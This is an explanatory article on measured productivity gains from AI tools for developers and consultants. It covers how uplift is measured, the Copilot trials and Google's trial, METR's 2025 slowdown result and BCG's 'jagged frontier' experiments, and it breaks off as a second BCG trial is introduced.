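# Measured productivity gains from AI tools for expert developers and scientists

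## What productivity uplift means and how it is measured

Productivity uplift is the factor by which access to artificial intelligence (AI) multiplies a person's speed, output or value produced, compared with working without it. An uplift of 1 means no change, 2 means a doubling, and anything below 1 means the person would do better without AI. Most of the research concerns large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers have studied software developers most, partly because their work leaves detailed records. Fewer studies cover consultants and scientists.

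Results vary widely. Developers using AI in one early experiment finished a programming exercise in less than half the usual time, while developers in a 2025 trial took about a fifth longer when they could use AI. Some of this variation is real, because the people, work and tools differed, but some arises because researchers used the same name for different measurements.

People who forecast AI progress follow these numbers because programmers and researchers build AI companies' products, so tools that speed up their work could also speed up the development of the next tools. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, treats developer productivity as an important input to estimates of how much AI accelerates AI research.

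Uplift is hard to measure because it compares a person using an AI tool with the same person working without it, and nobody can do the same piece of work for the first time twice. Researchers have to use something else in place of the missing comparison, such as other tasks, other people, or the worker's own guess.

### Time, output and value

A researcher could measure a developer's productivity at fixing bugs by how long each bug takes her, how many she fixes in a month, or how much the fixes are worth to the people who use her program. AI can change these three measures by different amounts and even in opposite directions.

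Time per task is the easiest measure to interpret, provided the task stays the same. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had developers write down each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, so that AI could not influence what counted as a task. But in a later METR trial, some developers reported writing more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other, and some worked on something else while the AI ran, which made it hard to tell how long the first task had taken.

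The amount of output is easier to measure. Companies and code-hosting sites already log how many lines a developer writes, how many commits (saved batches of changes) she makes, and how many pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base, which others review before merging them) she opens. But as Becker and colleagues point out, AI can raise all of these counts without raising productivity, because the code can get wordier or people can split one change into several. In their own trial, developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour of work when they could use AI, yet the tasks took longer. The difference in code was not statistically significant, but counting only lines would have suggested a productivity gain, whereas timing the tasks suggested a loss.

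Employers and society ultimately care about value, which is the hardest measure to observe. Suppose the developer uses an AI tool to build a dashboard in one hour that would have taken her ten by hand. She is ten times as fast on that task, but she would never have spent ten hours on it, because the dashboard was only worth about two hours of her time. Her hour with AI therefore produced about two hours' worth of value, an uplift of about 2. This shift toward work that AI has made faster is called task substitution, and METR lists it among the reasons why differences in time may not represent differences in value.

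### Percentages of time and multiples of speed

Becker and colleagues define the change in completion time as

$$S = \frac{\text{expected time with AI allowed}}{\text{expected time with AI disallowed}} - 1$$

so that −50% means half the time and +100% means twice the time. To get from there to speed, divide 1 by (1 + S). Readers, and quite a few writers, skip this step.

| Change in completion time | A one-hour task now takes | Speed compared with no AI |
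|---|---|---|
| 19% longer | 71 minutes | 0.84 times |
| 18% shorter | 49 minutes | 1.22 times |
| 50% shorter | 30 minutes | 2 times |
| 55% shorter | 27 minutes | 2.2 times |

Time can fall by at most 100%, but speed can rise without limit, so the gap between the two percentages widens as the effect grows. Confusing them is harmless when the effect is near zero but misleading at 55%. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2023 experiment with GitHub's Copilot as programmers working "55% faster", which a reader could fairly take to mean 1.55 times the speed. The programmers actually took 55% less time, which is 2.2 times the speed. Becker and colleagues also use "speedup" and "slowdown" for percentages of time, and acknowledge in a footnote that this is a mild abuse of language because the words refer to rates.

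The choice of what to average can also change the result. If AI halves the time for one task and doubles it for another of the same length, average time rises by 25%, but so does average speed. The first average suggests a slowdown and the second a speedup. Becker and colleagues avoid this problem by using logarithms of time, so that a halving and a doubling cancel out.

### Assigning AI by chance to tasks, people or firms

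A randomized controlled trial assigns access to AI at random, so that the groups otherwise differ only by chance. Early trials often took place under laboratory conditions, with a short exercise chosen by the researchers. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that these conditions are artificial and that it is unclear how far the results carry over to ordinary work. Field experiments cover longer periods and real workflows, but they cost more and are harder to organize. In both kinds of trial, the choice of which unit to randomize matters a good deal.

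Randomizing by task means that each person does some work with AI and some without. Becker and colleagues used a simulated coin flip to assign nearly all of the 246 tasks that their 16 developers completed. Each developer is compared with herself, so differences in skill between people largely cancel out, and a small group can be enough. However, every participant must agree to do part of her work without AI, which creates a selection effect by keeping away those who depend on it most. The design also misses any work that a person takes on only because AI exists, since tasks are listed before they are randomized. Habits can also carry over between conditions. For example, a developer whose unaided skills decline while she uses AI will be slower on the no-AI tasks, which makes the tool look more helpful than it is.

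Randomizing by person means participants don't have to switch between working with and without AI, and it lets researchers observe a whole working pattern, including which tasks people choose. But it compares different people, whose output varies widely for reasons unrelated to AI. METR considered this design for its own trials and concluded that it would reduce selection bias in tasks, increase selection bias in participants, and have less power to detect an effect.

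Comparing developers with and without AI is harder when they work together, because a developer without AI may review, reuse or wait for the code of a teammate who has it. Assigning access by team reduces this problem but leaves fewer units to compare. The registration for *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work* covers three field experiments with Copilot. Accenture randomized access by individual, an unnamed company by team, and Microsoft by team for half of its teams and by individual for the rest. In all three, developers then decided whether to use it.

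Experiments can also compare whole firms. For *Mapping AI into Production*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, researchers gave a randomly chosen subset of 515 startups information about how other firms had reorganized their work around AI. Those startups completed 12% more tasks than the control group, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers, and earned 1.9 times the revenue. The gap between the task and revenue results shows how much measured uplift depends on whether a study counts output or value. Only an experiment on firms can detect gains that depend on reorganizing a business, but a few firms can dominate the results. The revenue gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above, so the typical startup may have gained much less. The control firms could also use AI, so the experiment measured the effect of knowing where to apply AI, not of having access to it.

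### What a confidence interval shows

A trial's result would differ somewhat if chance had selected or assigned the people or tasks differently. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of effect sizes compatible with the data. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect.

In the trial by Becker and colleagues, developers took an estimated 19% longer with AI tools, and METR gives the interval as +2% to +39%. This means they worked at 0.98 to 0.72 times their speed without the tools. At the low end, a 40-hour job takes another 48 minutes, which would be hard to notice. At the high end, a five-day job takes almost seven days. The data make a speedup unlikely for these developers on these tasks, but the size of the slowdown remains uncertain.

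A study of only 16 developers can yield this much because it randomly assigned individual tasks, so the sample size that matters most is the 246 tasks. Before each assignment, the developer forecast how long the task would take without AI. In the raw averages, AI tasks took 34% longer, partly because their forecasts were already longer (116 minutes on average, against 106 for the other tasks). Adjusting for the forecasts reduced the difference to 19% and removed much of the noise from differences in task size. Precision grows with the square root of the sample size, so halving the width of the interval would take roughly four times as many tasks.

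A larger sample does not guarantee a narrower interval. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* pooled the three Copilot experiments, with 4,867 developers, and found a 26.08% increase in completed tasks with a standard error of 10.3%. The standard error measures the typical size of chance variation, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from roughly 6% to 46%. That is about as wide as the interval from 16 developers, though the comparison is loose because the scales differ. The interval is wide because output varies enormously from one developer to the next and not everyone with access adopted the tool.

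Even a narrow confidence interval would account only for chance, not for whether 16 veterans of large open-source projects resemble a newly hired programmer at a bank. When Becker and colleagues recomputed their interval treating the developers as a random sample too, it was somewhat wider.

### Records and surveys

Observational studies analyze records of ordinary work instead of randomly assigning people to use AI. Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, for files and labels that AI tools leave behind. Such studies can be much larger than trials and don't disrupt anyone's work. Their weakness is that people choose whether to adopt AI. Robbes and colleagues found that AI-assisted commits are larger than those that humans wrote alone, but this could mean that AI lets people do more, that people give their larger jobs to AI, or that AI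 writes longer code. The staggered difference-in-differences method partly addresses this problem by comparing changes in groups that adopt a tool earlier with changes in groups that adopt it later. It works only if the groups would otherwise have followed similar trends. Records are also incomplete because users can turn off the labels.

Surveys are a cheap way to collect people's own accounts of their work, including effort, satisfaction and the worth of what they produced, which logs don't contain. But to estimate their own uplift, respondents have to imagine how long the work would have taken without AI, and they can get this badly wrong. Developers in the trial by Becker and colleagues believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, when it had increased it by 19%. The wording of a question can also make answers ambiguous. Someone who disagrees that AI has improved their productivity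 may mean that it stayed the same or that it fell.

In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed 45 papers and industry reports on AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or something close to it, of which a typical study uses about five. Time is the most common category, but even "task completion time" is recorded variously as minutes on a clock, an estimated percentage, a rating on an agreement scale, or a remark in an interview. The category for effects on the organization, such as impact on the company, has just two measures. Because the measures varied so much, the reviewers judged a pooled average infeasible and instead counted how many effects went in each direction.

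Of 167 results, 63% were positive and 10% negative. The positive share was 71% among results based on people's perceptions and 55% among those based on objective measurement. The reviewers call this comparison exploratory because several results often come from the same paper, but it is consistent with what happened with the 16 developers. Surveys are the most common method in the literature, used in 26 of the 45 papers.

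### Coding assistants and coding agents

The tools changed during these years. A coding assistant suggests code or answers questions while a person writes the program. The simplest form is autocomplete. When a developer types the name of a function that adds two numbers, for example, the tool proposes the line that adds them. The developer accepts or rejects each suggestion.

Robbes and colleagues define a coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools and aims to complete a goal. Given a task, the model proposes an action, such as reading a file, editing it or running the project's tests. Surrounding software carries out the action, sometimes only after the user approves it, and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next step. The loop ends when the model marks the task as complete. Meanwhile the developer can do something else, and some agents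 submit the pull request themselves.

According to Robbes and colleagues, agents emerged as everyday tools in the first half of 2025, with rapid growth from March. They estimate that between 22% and 29% of the projects in their sample had adopted agents by February 2026. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census from October 2026, found a file of written instructions for agents in 26.3% of 22,854 popular and active projects, and in 59.6% of the 89 most popular. These figures count projects that show some trace of agents and don't measure how much work agents do there.

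Each result therefore applies to a particular generation of tools. The three Copilot experiments ran in 2022 and 2023 and measured the effect of code completion, using a version of Copilot based on GPT-3.5 (InfoQ, 2024). The trial by Becker and colleagues ran from February to June 2025, during the transition from code completion to agents. Its developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. They used its agent mode in 55% of the tasks where they could use AI, but worked alongside the agent rather than leaving it to run alone. METR's follow-up began in August 2025, when similar developers were increasingly using agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

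## The first trials of coding assistants, 2022 to 2024

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, opened its coding assistant Copilot to the public in June 2022. Copilot ran on OpenAI's Codex model and, at the time, could suggest code but could not run it to check whether it worked.

### Ninety-five freelancers and a toy server

The most quoted figure about AI and programming comes from a trial that ended just before that launch. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) recruited 95 JavaScript programmers through the freelance marketplace Upwork and randomly assigned 45 to use Copilot and 50 to work without it. Most participants were between 25 and 34 and came from India or Pakistan. They averaged six years of coding experience, and their median income was between $10,000 and $19,000 a year.

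Every participant wrote a toy HTTP server, a simple version of the program that answers a browser's requests for web pages. It only had to read a request as text and return the right reply as text, either the contents of a file or one of a few error codes, without using a network. Participants started from a skeleton of the program, could see the twelve automatic tests it had to pass, and could search the web as usual. The clock ran until a participant first submitted a version that passed all twelve tests. Faster participants earned more, from $160 for finishing within 30 minutes down to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

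The Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the control group took 161, a 55.8% reduction in completion time (95% interval 21% to 89%). This means the Copilot group was 2.26 times as fast (interval 1.27 to about 9 times). The trial is good evidence that Copilot helped with this exercise, but the interval is too wide to give a reliable estimate of how much.

Those averages cover only the people who finished, 35 in each group, or 78% of the Copilot group and 70% of the control group. Although people were assigned at random, the finishers in the two groups may not be comparable. The true time saving was larger than reported if the slowest programmers were likelier to give up without Copilot, and smaller if the people who gave up with Copilot were those it had helped least. Five people in the Copilot group also never completed the sign-up and started without the tool, which if anything reduced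 the measured effect.

Afterwards, the researchers asked the freelancers in both groups to estimate how much Copilot raised productivity. Both groups' estimates averaged 35%, although the control group had only watched a one-minute video about the tool. Peng and colleagues call this an underestimate, since the measured reduction in completion time was 55.8%. If participants were thinking of speed, they underestimated by more, because that reduction means working 2.26 times as fast, a gain of 126%. By contrast, the developers in the 2025 trial overestimated the benefit.

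Three of the paper's four authors worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which sell Copilot. The paper describes its other limits. It didn't measure the quality of the code, and it used a standardized exercise because that is easy to time, though the results show little about large shared projects.

### Copilot at three companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work*, published in *Management Science* in 2026, covers the same tool in developers' ordinary jobs. Two of its six authors, Sida Peng and Mert Demirer, also worked on the freelancer trial. Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 electronics manufacturer ran the experiments to decide how widely to adopt Copilot and then shared the data.

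The main outcome was the number of pull requests a developer completed each week, which the authors treat as completed tasks. The weights in the last row are calculated from the published standard errors.

| | Microsoft | Accenture | Electronics manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | September 2022 to April 2023 | July to December 2023 | September to October 2023 |
| Developers analyzed | 1,521 | 316 | 3,030 |
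| Who got access | About half | 61% | Everyone, in random order by team |
| Encouragement | Emails | Emails, training, managers | None |
| Weekly pull requests per developer beforehand | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| Effect of using Copilot | +27% | +18% | +54% |
| 95% interval | +2% to +53% | −19% to +55% | −30% to +138% |
| Weight in the pooled 26% | 64% | 30% | 6% |

A typical Accenture developer completed only about one pull request every eight weeks, which reflects the kind of work Accenture's developers do. Microsoft's developers mostly maintain the company's own products, and their changes go through automated checks and at least one reviewer. Accenture's developers, who were in Southeast Asia, change clients' live systems, where mistakes are more serious, so each change goes through several rounds of review. The manufacturer is described only in general terms to keep it anonymous. Developers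 at such firms write the software inside devices and on assembly lines, and release it in planned batches.

The paper suggests some possible reasons why the effects might differ. Accenture's client work may involve less common programming languages, for which Copilot had fewer training examples. Its managers also pressed staff to try the tool, so some people may have adopted it to please their boss, whereas Microsoft's adopters were more likely to be those who expected to benefit. Data from only three firms were not enough to test these explanations.

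### From an offer of Copilot to its use

Across the three firms, 30% to 40% of developers never tried Copilot. At Microsoft, 8.5% of those with access signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminder emails in February 2023 raised that to 42.5%. Shortly afterwards, the company gave the control group access too, because its members had begun asking for it.

Simply comparing users with non-users would bring back the selection effect that the experiment was meant to remove. Instead, the authors use the random offer as what economists call an instrument. An instrument changes whether people use the tool but affects their output in no other way. The effect of use is then a ratio:

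$$\text{effect of use} = \frac{\text{difference in output between those offered Copilot and the rest}}{\text{difference in the share using it}}$$

In the first 29 weeks of the Microsoft trial, developers who were offered Copilot completed 3.9% more pull requests than those who were not. Most people signed up late, so the offer raised the share using Copilot by an average of only about 18 percentage points over those weeks. If the offer had no effect on developers who ignored it, the whole 3.9% came from the additional 18% who used Copilot, which implies that they completed about 22% more pull requests on average.

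The division magnifies the noise along with the effect. The standard error was 3.8 points on the 3.9% estimate and 22 points on the 22% estimate. This is the main reason the result is so imprecise despite a sample of thousands of developers. Output was also very uneven to begin with. Developers at Microsoft completed no pull requests in 63% of weeks, while one developer-week in the raw data had 892. At the manufacturer, teams differed in access for at most six weeks, so the firm has 6% of the weight despite having 62% of the developers.

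To gain precision, *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work* kept the data from after the control groups received access and gave more weight to the weeks in which adoption differed most between the groups. This is sensible, but it changes the estimates. Without the weighting, the online appendix reports a pooled gain of 18.7% with a standard error of 15.1, against 26.1% and 10.3 in the headline result. The Microsoft estimate moves from 10.5% to 27.4%. These differences are well within the margins of error. Still, the researchers had a good deal of freedom in choosing the analysis, because nobody registered a plan in advance. Peng registered the trial in October 2024, after the experiments had ended. An earlier analysis, summarized in *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), put the gains from access at 12.9% to 21.8% for Microsoft and 7.5%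 to 8.7% for Accenture.

Accenture began a fourth experiment in April 2023 and abandoned it when layoffs removed 42% of the participants. The main result excludes this experiment because records of who used Copilot are incomplete. On the assumption that nobody in the control group used Copilot before October 2023, Copilot users completed 39% fewer pull requests, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Including the experiment lowers the pooled estimate to 21.3%.

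The 26% applies to developers who took up Copilot because they were offered it. The effect on developers who ignored the offer could be larger or smaller. A manager deciding whether to buy licenses might care more about the average effect on everyone with access, including those who never open the tool. In the early months at Microsoft and Accenture, that average was a 4.7% increase in pull requests, with a standard error of 3.6 points. It would presumably have grown as more people adopted Copilot.

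The evidence on quality is mixed. At Microsoft, the share of pull requests that reviewers approved rose by about 10% after developers adopted Copilot. At Accenture, the share of compilations that succeeded fell by about 17%, possibly because developers were accepting suggestions and compiling to see whether they worked.

### A harder task inside Google

A trial at Google tried to combine the real work of the field experiments, which could only count pull requests, with the clean measure of time in the freelancer trial, which used an artificial exercise. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) recruited 96 of the company's full-time engineers in June and July 2024, all of whom knew C++ and had worked there for at least a year. After everyone had been trained in the tools, the researchers randomly assigned 48 to work with the AI features on and 48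 with them off.

By this time engineers could turn on more AI features. One completed code as the engineer typed, and another adjusted pasted code to fit its new surroundings. A third, called Natural Language to Code, let her select code and describe the change she wanted in ordinary words. It came closest to the later agents, but it only proposed a change for her to accept or reject. She still had to find the right files and run the tests herself.

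The researchers started from the freelancers' exercise and looked for a task closer to what Google engineers regularly do. Participants received ten unfamiliar files containing 474 lines of code. They had to add a service that recorded a fictional product's messages in Google's internal storage system, which meant editing several kinds of file and learning the company's conventions for such services. They were done when all the tests passed.

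Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, 16% less than the 114 minutes taken by those without it. The researchers compared the logarithms of the times, which reduces the influence of a few very long sessions, and found a p-value of 0.038. If the tools had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

The paper's main estimate is that the AI group took 21% less time, which is 1.27 times the speed. This estimate adjusts for each engineer's seniority, usual coding hours and use of AI tools. The adjustment matters because the AI group happened to include more heavy coders, who finished sooner with or without AI. In the AI group, 44% said they coded for at least five hours a day, compared with 28% of the control group. Without the adjustment, the same kind of model gives a 26% reduction in time. The adjusted estimate has a 95% interval from 40% less time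 to 3% more, so it narrowly includes no effect.

Paradis and colleagues acknowledge that they were evaluating their own employer's tools. Outsiders couldn't repeat the trial because the tools and the code are private.

### From a short exercise to a large code base

The usual summary of these results is that the gains shrank as the work became more realistic. The freelancers worked 126% faster, while developers in the three-company study completed 26% more tasks, a gain about a fifth as large. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, notes that every extension of the freelancer result to a broader population found a smaller gain, but it puts the three-company gain at roughly half the freelancers' because it compares a reduction in time with an increase in output.

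Sampling error could explain much of this gap. The low end of the freelancers' interval is 1.27 times the speed, which matches Google's estimate and is close to the companies' 1.26. All three studies are therefore compatible with a gain of about a quarter, in which case the freelancer trial overestimated the gain by chance. They are also compatible with a large real difference in gains between toy programs and paid work, and there are good reasons to expect one.

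One reason is that the toy server suited the tool. The instructions specified exactly what the program should do, the tests showed when it was done, and there was almost no existing code to understand. Copilot was also trained on public code from GitHub, which includes many simple web servers but not the private conventions of a company's own systems.

Another is that developers do much more than write code. Suppose that Copilot cuts the time for some of a developer's work by 55.8%, as in the freelancer trial, and does nothing for the rest. Her total output rises by 26% if that work takes up 37% of her time. Both results could be exactly right for a developer who spends the rest of her week in meetings, reading code and reviewing other people's changes. According to the company study, too, time saved on coding may not all turn into more code.

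Paradis and colleagues suspect instead that the people made the difference, since freelancers on Upwork probably vary more in skill than engineers at Google. The trials can't settle this because they differed in participants, task and tool. Some smaller experiments found gains in between. In *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (2025), students changing an existing program took 14 minutes with Copilot and 21 without, or 35% less time. This suggests that working with existing code does not by itself eliminate the gain. *Echoes of AI* (2025) reports that about 100 participants at ANZ Bank solved short Python problems 42% faster with Copilot.

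Google's task still left out much of what makes large code bases hard to work on. It involved 474 lines, had a clear end point and was designed to take no more than three hours. The code was also new to everyone, so AI could save time on learning how it worked. Someone who has maintained a project for years already knows that, and has less to gain from a tool that explains or guesses it. The developers who were slower with AI in the 2025 trial were working on projects they had maintained for years.

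*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combined 16 estimates and found an average gain of 0.33 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.58. It estimated that 99% of the variation between studies came from something other than sampling error. The results vary so much that the pooled average is a poor guide to any particular team.

### Which developers gained most

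The early trials are also the source of the claim that AI helps novices most. The best evidence comes from Microsoft, the only one of the three companies where the researchers knew each developer's tenure and level. By the end of the data, 81.6% of developers with shorter tenure had tried Copilot, compared with 72.1% of those with longer tenure. Among users, the shorter-tenure group completed an estimated 39% more pull requests and the longer-tenure group 13% more. The estimated increases were 40% for developers in junior positions and 7% for those in senior positions.

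The difference in adoption is well established, but the gains may not have differed. If Copilot helped both groups equally, chance would produce a tenure gap this large about 21% of the time and a job-level gap this large 13% of the time. A February 2025 draft of *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work* reported that Copilot significantly raised output for newer and more junior developers but not for the others. The June version described the same pattern as noisy and not statistically significant, though it pointed in the same direction for pull requests, commits and attempts to compile code, whether successful or not.

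Tenure is also a rough stand-in for experience. The dividing line was the median time at Microsoft, somewhere between two and four years, so a programmer with 20 years of experience who had recently joined the company counted as short-tenure. When the researchers instead sorted developers by how many pull requests they had completed before the experiment, the bottom quarter gained 15%, the next quarter 53%, the third 31% and the top quarter 18%. The bottom quarter's gain was the smallest, which does not fit the idea that AI simply helps the weakest developers most.

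Several things could explain why newer employees had larger measured gains. The study cites earlier research in which younger workers took up new technology more readily. Newer employees were also more likely to keep using Copilot after the first month, perhaps because they expected more from it. The study counts anyone who has ever tried Copilot as a user, so if more veterans tried it and gave up, their measured gain would be low even if Copilot helped those who stayed as much as it helped newcomers. Developers who had been less productive before the experiment also accepted slightly more of Copilot's suggestions, 25.9% against 24.2% for those who had been more productive. It seems plausible that a suggestion is worth more to someone who wouldn't have thought of it, but none of these experiments tested that directly.

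Other early studies also mostly found larger gains among less experienced developers. In the freelancer trial, people with fewer years of experience seemed to benefit more, though the difference was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.063). Those who coded for more hours a day clearly benefited more. At ANZ Bank, the participants who were least proficient in Python gained most. *Sea Change in Software Development* (Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards, 2023) analysed the records of about 935,000 Copilot users and also found the largest benefit among the less experienced, but it had no randomly chosen comparison group.

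*Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) reports that a 2023 study by the consulting firm McKinsey of its own developers found the reverse, with smaller gains for less experienced developers and for complex tasks. The Google researchers had predicted that senior engineers and heavy coders would gain more. Their estimates leaned that way, but neither was statistically significant, and the p-value for seniority was 0.71, which is no evidence of a seniority effect. They suggest that heavy coders might benefit more because the tools of 2024 left so much checking and correcting to the user, and that AI could not yet close a skill gap on complex tasks. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 has also tended to show larger gains for experienced developers.

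## Experiments with consultants and product developers, 2023 to 2025

Most professional work can't be checked by running tests, as software can. A launch plan or a memo to a chief executive can be good in many ways, so researchers usually need people to grade it. An early experiment that used human graders took place at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm.

### The BCG consultants

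In spring 2023, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues tested how 758 BCG consultants worked with GPT-4, then the strongest model available (*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, 2023). They made up about 7% of the firm's consultants below management level. BCG hires around 1% of its applicants, so even the weakest participants were highly selected, though most were early in their careers. Honest effort counted toward their annual bonuses, and supervisors were told who performed in the top 20%. Three of the nine authors worked for BCG, which also collected the data, and a fourth advised the firm.

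The researchers randomly assigned 385 consultants to a product development task and 373 to a business case. Everyone first did a similar task without AI, which gave a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned each consultant to continue without AI, use GPT-4 through a chat tool, or use GPT-4 with some training, which consisted of videos and documents on writing good prompts.

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) published the results in the journal *Organization Science* under the same title, after having the product answers graded again. The table gives the 2026 figures.

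| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New product (385 people)** | | | |
| Average grade, 1 to 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Share of the 18 questions answered | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Minutes to reach the last question | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| **Business case (373 people)** | | | |
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Minutes taken | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Grade for coherence, 1 to 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

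### A new shoe in 90 minutes

The product developers had 90 minutes to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch. They answered 18 questions that asked for at least ten ideas, market segments, slogans, a focus group, a press release and an inspirational memo to employees. A footwear executive confirmed that the questions covered nearly all of his company's process. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 gave useful answers to straightforward prompts.

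AI improved all three outcomes. Consultants with GPT-4 answered about 12% more of the questions and reached the last one in 25% less time, or 1.34 times as fast. Nobody could leave early, so the last question was a long one that filled the remaining time. The control group took an average of 84 of the 90 minutes to reach it, so the time limit may have cut off the group's slowest members and hidden part of the difference.

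The measured quality gain depends on who did the grading. In 2023, with two graders per answer, Dell'Acqua and colleagues put it at 38% with GPT-4 alone and 42.5% with GPT-4 plus training. In 2026, with three graders per answer, all of them business students, the gains were 30% and 34%. When GPT-4 did the grading, they were 17% and 19%, mostly because it gave the unaided work 7.1 out of 10, while the students gave it 4.4. The gains in points were similar under both sets of grades.

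A percentage on a ten-point scale is therefore hard to interpret by itself. Based on the published test statistics, a randomly chosen consultant with GPT-4 has a higher average grade than a randomly chosen consultant without it about 93% of the time. With training, the figure is 98%, and very few effects in this literature are as consistent as these two.

To test whether graders simply liked the way GPT-4 writes, Dell'Acqua and colleagues had design students with footwear experience grade all 18 answers, and they found gains of 36% and 39%. In a narrower test, design students saw each shoe idea on its own and judged only its creativity, ignoring grammar and spelling. Ideas from AI users scored 12% to 14% higher. This suggests that presentation accounts for part of the larger gains, although the narrower test covered only the first question.

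Many consultants changed little of what GPT-4 gave them. In 2023 the researchers compared each submitted answer with the closest reply in that person's chat log, on a scale where 1 means an exact copy. The most common average score was about 0.87, and people with training copied more. The researchers couldn't tell whether these consultants had stopped thinking or had refined the reply through several prompts before copying it. Either way, the grades largely reflect the quality of GPT-4's own answers to the study's questions about shoes. AI users' ideas also resembled one another more than the control group's, which would matter to a company that wants a wide choice of ideas.

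The 2023 paper is often cited for a larger gain among weaker consultants. Those in the bottom half on the baseline task scored 43% higher on the shoe task than they had on the baseline, while those in the top half scored 17% higher. Most early programming trials found the same pattern, but this comparison exaggerates it. Some consultants were in the bottom half because they did worse than usual on the baseline task, and they would have done better on the next task without any help. The baseline grade predicted the later grade only weakly, so this effect could be large.

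### A case built to mislead GPT-4

For the business case, the researchers wanted a problem that consultants would usually solve but that GPT-4 would get wrong if someone simply pasted in the instructions. They started from the type of case BCG uses in job interviews and needed several attempts. They wrote that it was hard to find a task on which these consultants would consistently beat GPT-4 because the model was surprisingly capable.

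The final case concerned Kleding, a fictional clothing company with separate brands for men, women and children. Consultants had up to an hour to write the chief executive a note of 500 to 750 words naming the brand most worth investing in to increase revenue. They received a spreadsheet of each brand's financial results and a file of interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but some details in the interviews changed the meaning of its numbers. A consultant who combined the two sources would reach a different conclusion from GPT-4, even if the model had the instructions and both sources.

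Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and training. Averaged over both AI groups, accuracy fell by 19 percentage points, and the error rate rose from about 16% to 35%. The abstract of the 2026 article describes this as "19% less likely", which slightly understates it, because a 19-point drop from 84.5% is a relative fall of 23%. Training seems to have reduced accuracy further, but the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

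The AI users had time to spare. Those with training finished in 26 minutes on average and could have used the other 34 to reread the interviews. BCG also had no reason to reward them for speed. A senior manager told the researchers that the firm does not consider hours spent when evaluating consultants who deliver their work on schedule.

Notes written with AI were also more convincing. Graders who did not know the right answer gave them a higher score for clarity, coherence and persuasiveness, whether or not the recommendation was right. By the paper's estimates, notes written with AI that recommended the wrong brand scored around 7, while correct notes written without it averaged 6. The estimate is rough because only about 20 people in the control group got the case wrong. Still, this is a serious problem for any study that relies on graders, including the shoe experiment, since a fluent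 answer can earn a high grade while giving bad advice.

### The jagged frontier

Dell'Acqua and colleagues explain the two results with what they call the jagged technological frontier, the boundary between tasks that people do better with AI and tasks that they do worse with it. The frontier is jagged because tasks that seem equally difficult can fall on opposite sides of it, so a consultant can't rely on how hard a task seems when deciding whether to use AI. She may find, for example, that AI writes a good launch plan but misreads a spreadsheet. Writing the business case note involved tasks on both sides of the frontier, because AI improved the argument but worsened the conclusion.

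The experiment shows that such tasks exist but not how common they are, because the researchers chose one set of questions on which GPT-4 did well and built one case on which it failed. For the same reason, averaging the two results would not give AI's effect on a consultant's week of work. Each consultant did only one kind of task, so the claim that the two kinds were similarly difficult rests on the designers' judgment. The researchers came up with the idea of a jagged frontier after registering their plan for the experiment.

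The idea has nevertheless held up as a description of how these tools fail. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that a tool that is very good on average can still be hard to use well, because the gains depend on whether people can find out where it is reliable. The consultants had used GPT-4 for at most an hour and a half by the end of the experiment, and nothing in the Kleding case indicated that the task was beyond what GPT-4 could do reliably.

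According to the 2026 article, any given task may move inside the frontier when a new model comes out. Every participant used GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023, and the article added new graders but no newer model. Current models would probably get the Kleding case right, but a rerun would be needed to confirm that.

The closest evidence on newer models comes from *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), which tested people on consulting, data-analysis and management tasks with models of different generations. The quality of the models' own work rose steadily with the computing power used to train them, but the quality of people's work with the models' help stayed flat. The paper's explanation is that people stop once the work seems good enough, so they never use the extra capability. If so, studies of people using old models may stay informative about the quality of assisted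 work for longer than expected, while underestimating what the newest models can do alone.

### Consultants doing data science

*GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports a second BCG trial, which tested whether AI could help consultants do work they had never trained for. In March and April 2024, nearly a thousand consultants were randomly assigned to use either ChatGPT with GPT-4 or web searches and sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. Both groups had 15 to 20 minutes of training in their method. Only 487 people finished, at similar rates in the two groups. Most of the researchers worked for BCG, one worked for OpenAI, and Wiles was a paid consultant to BCG during the trial.

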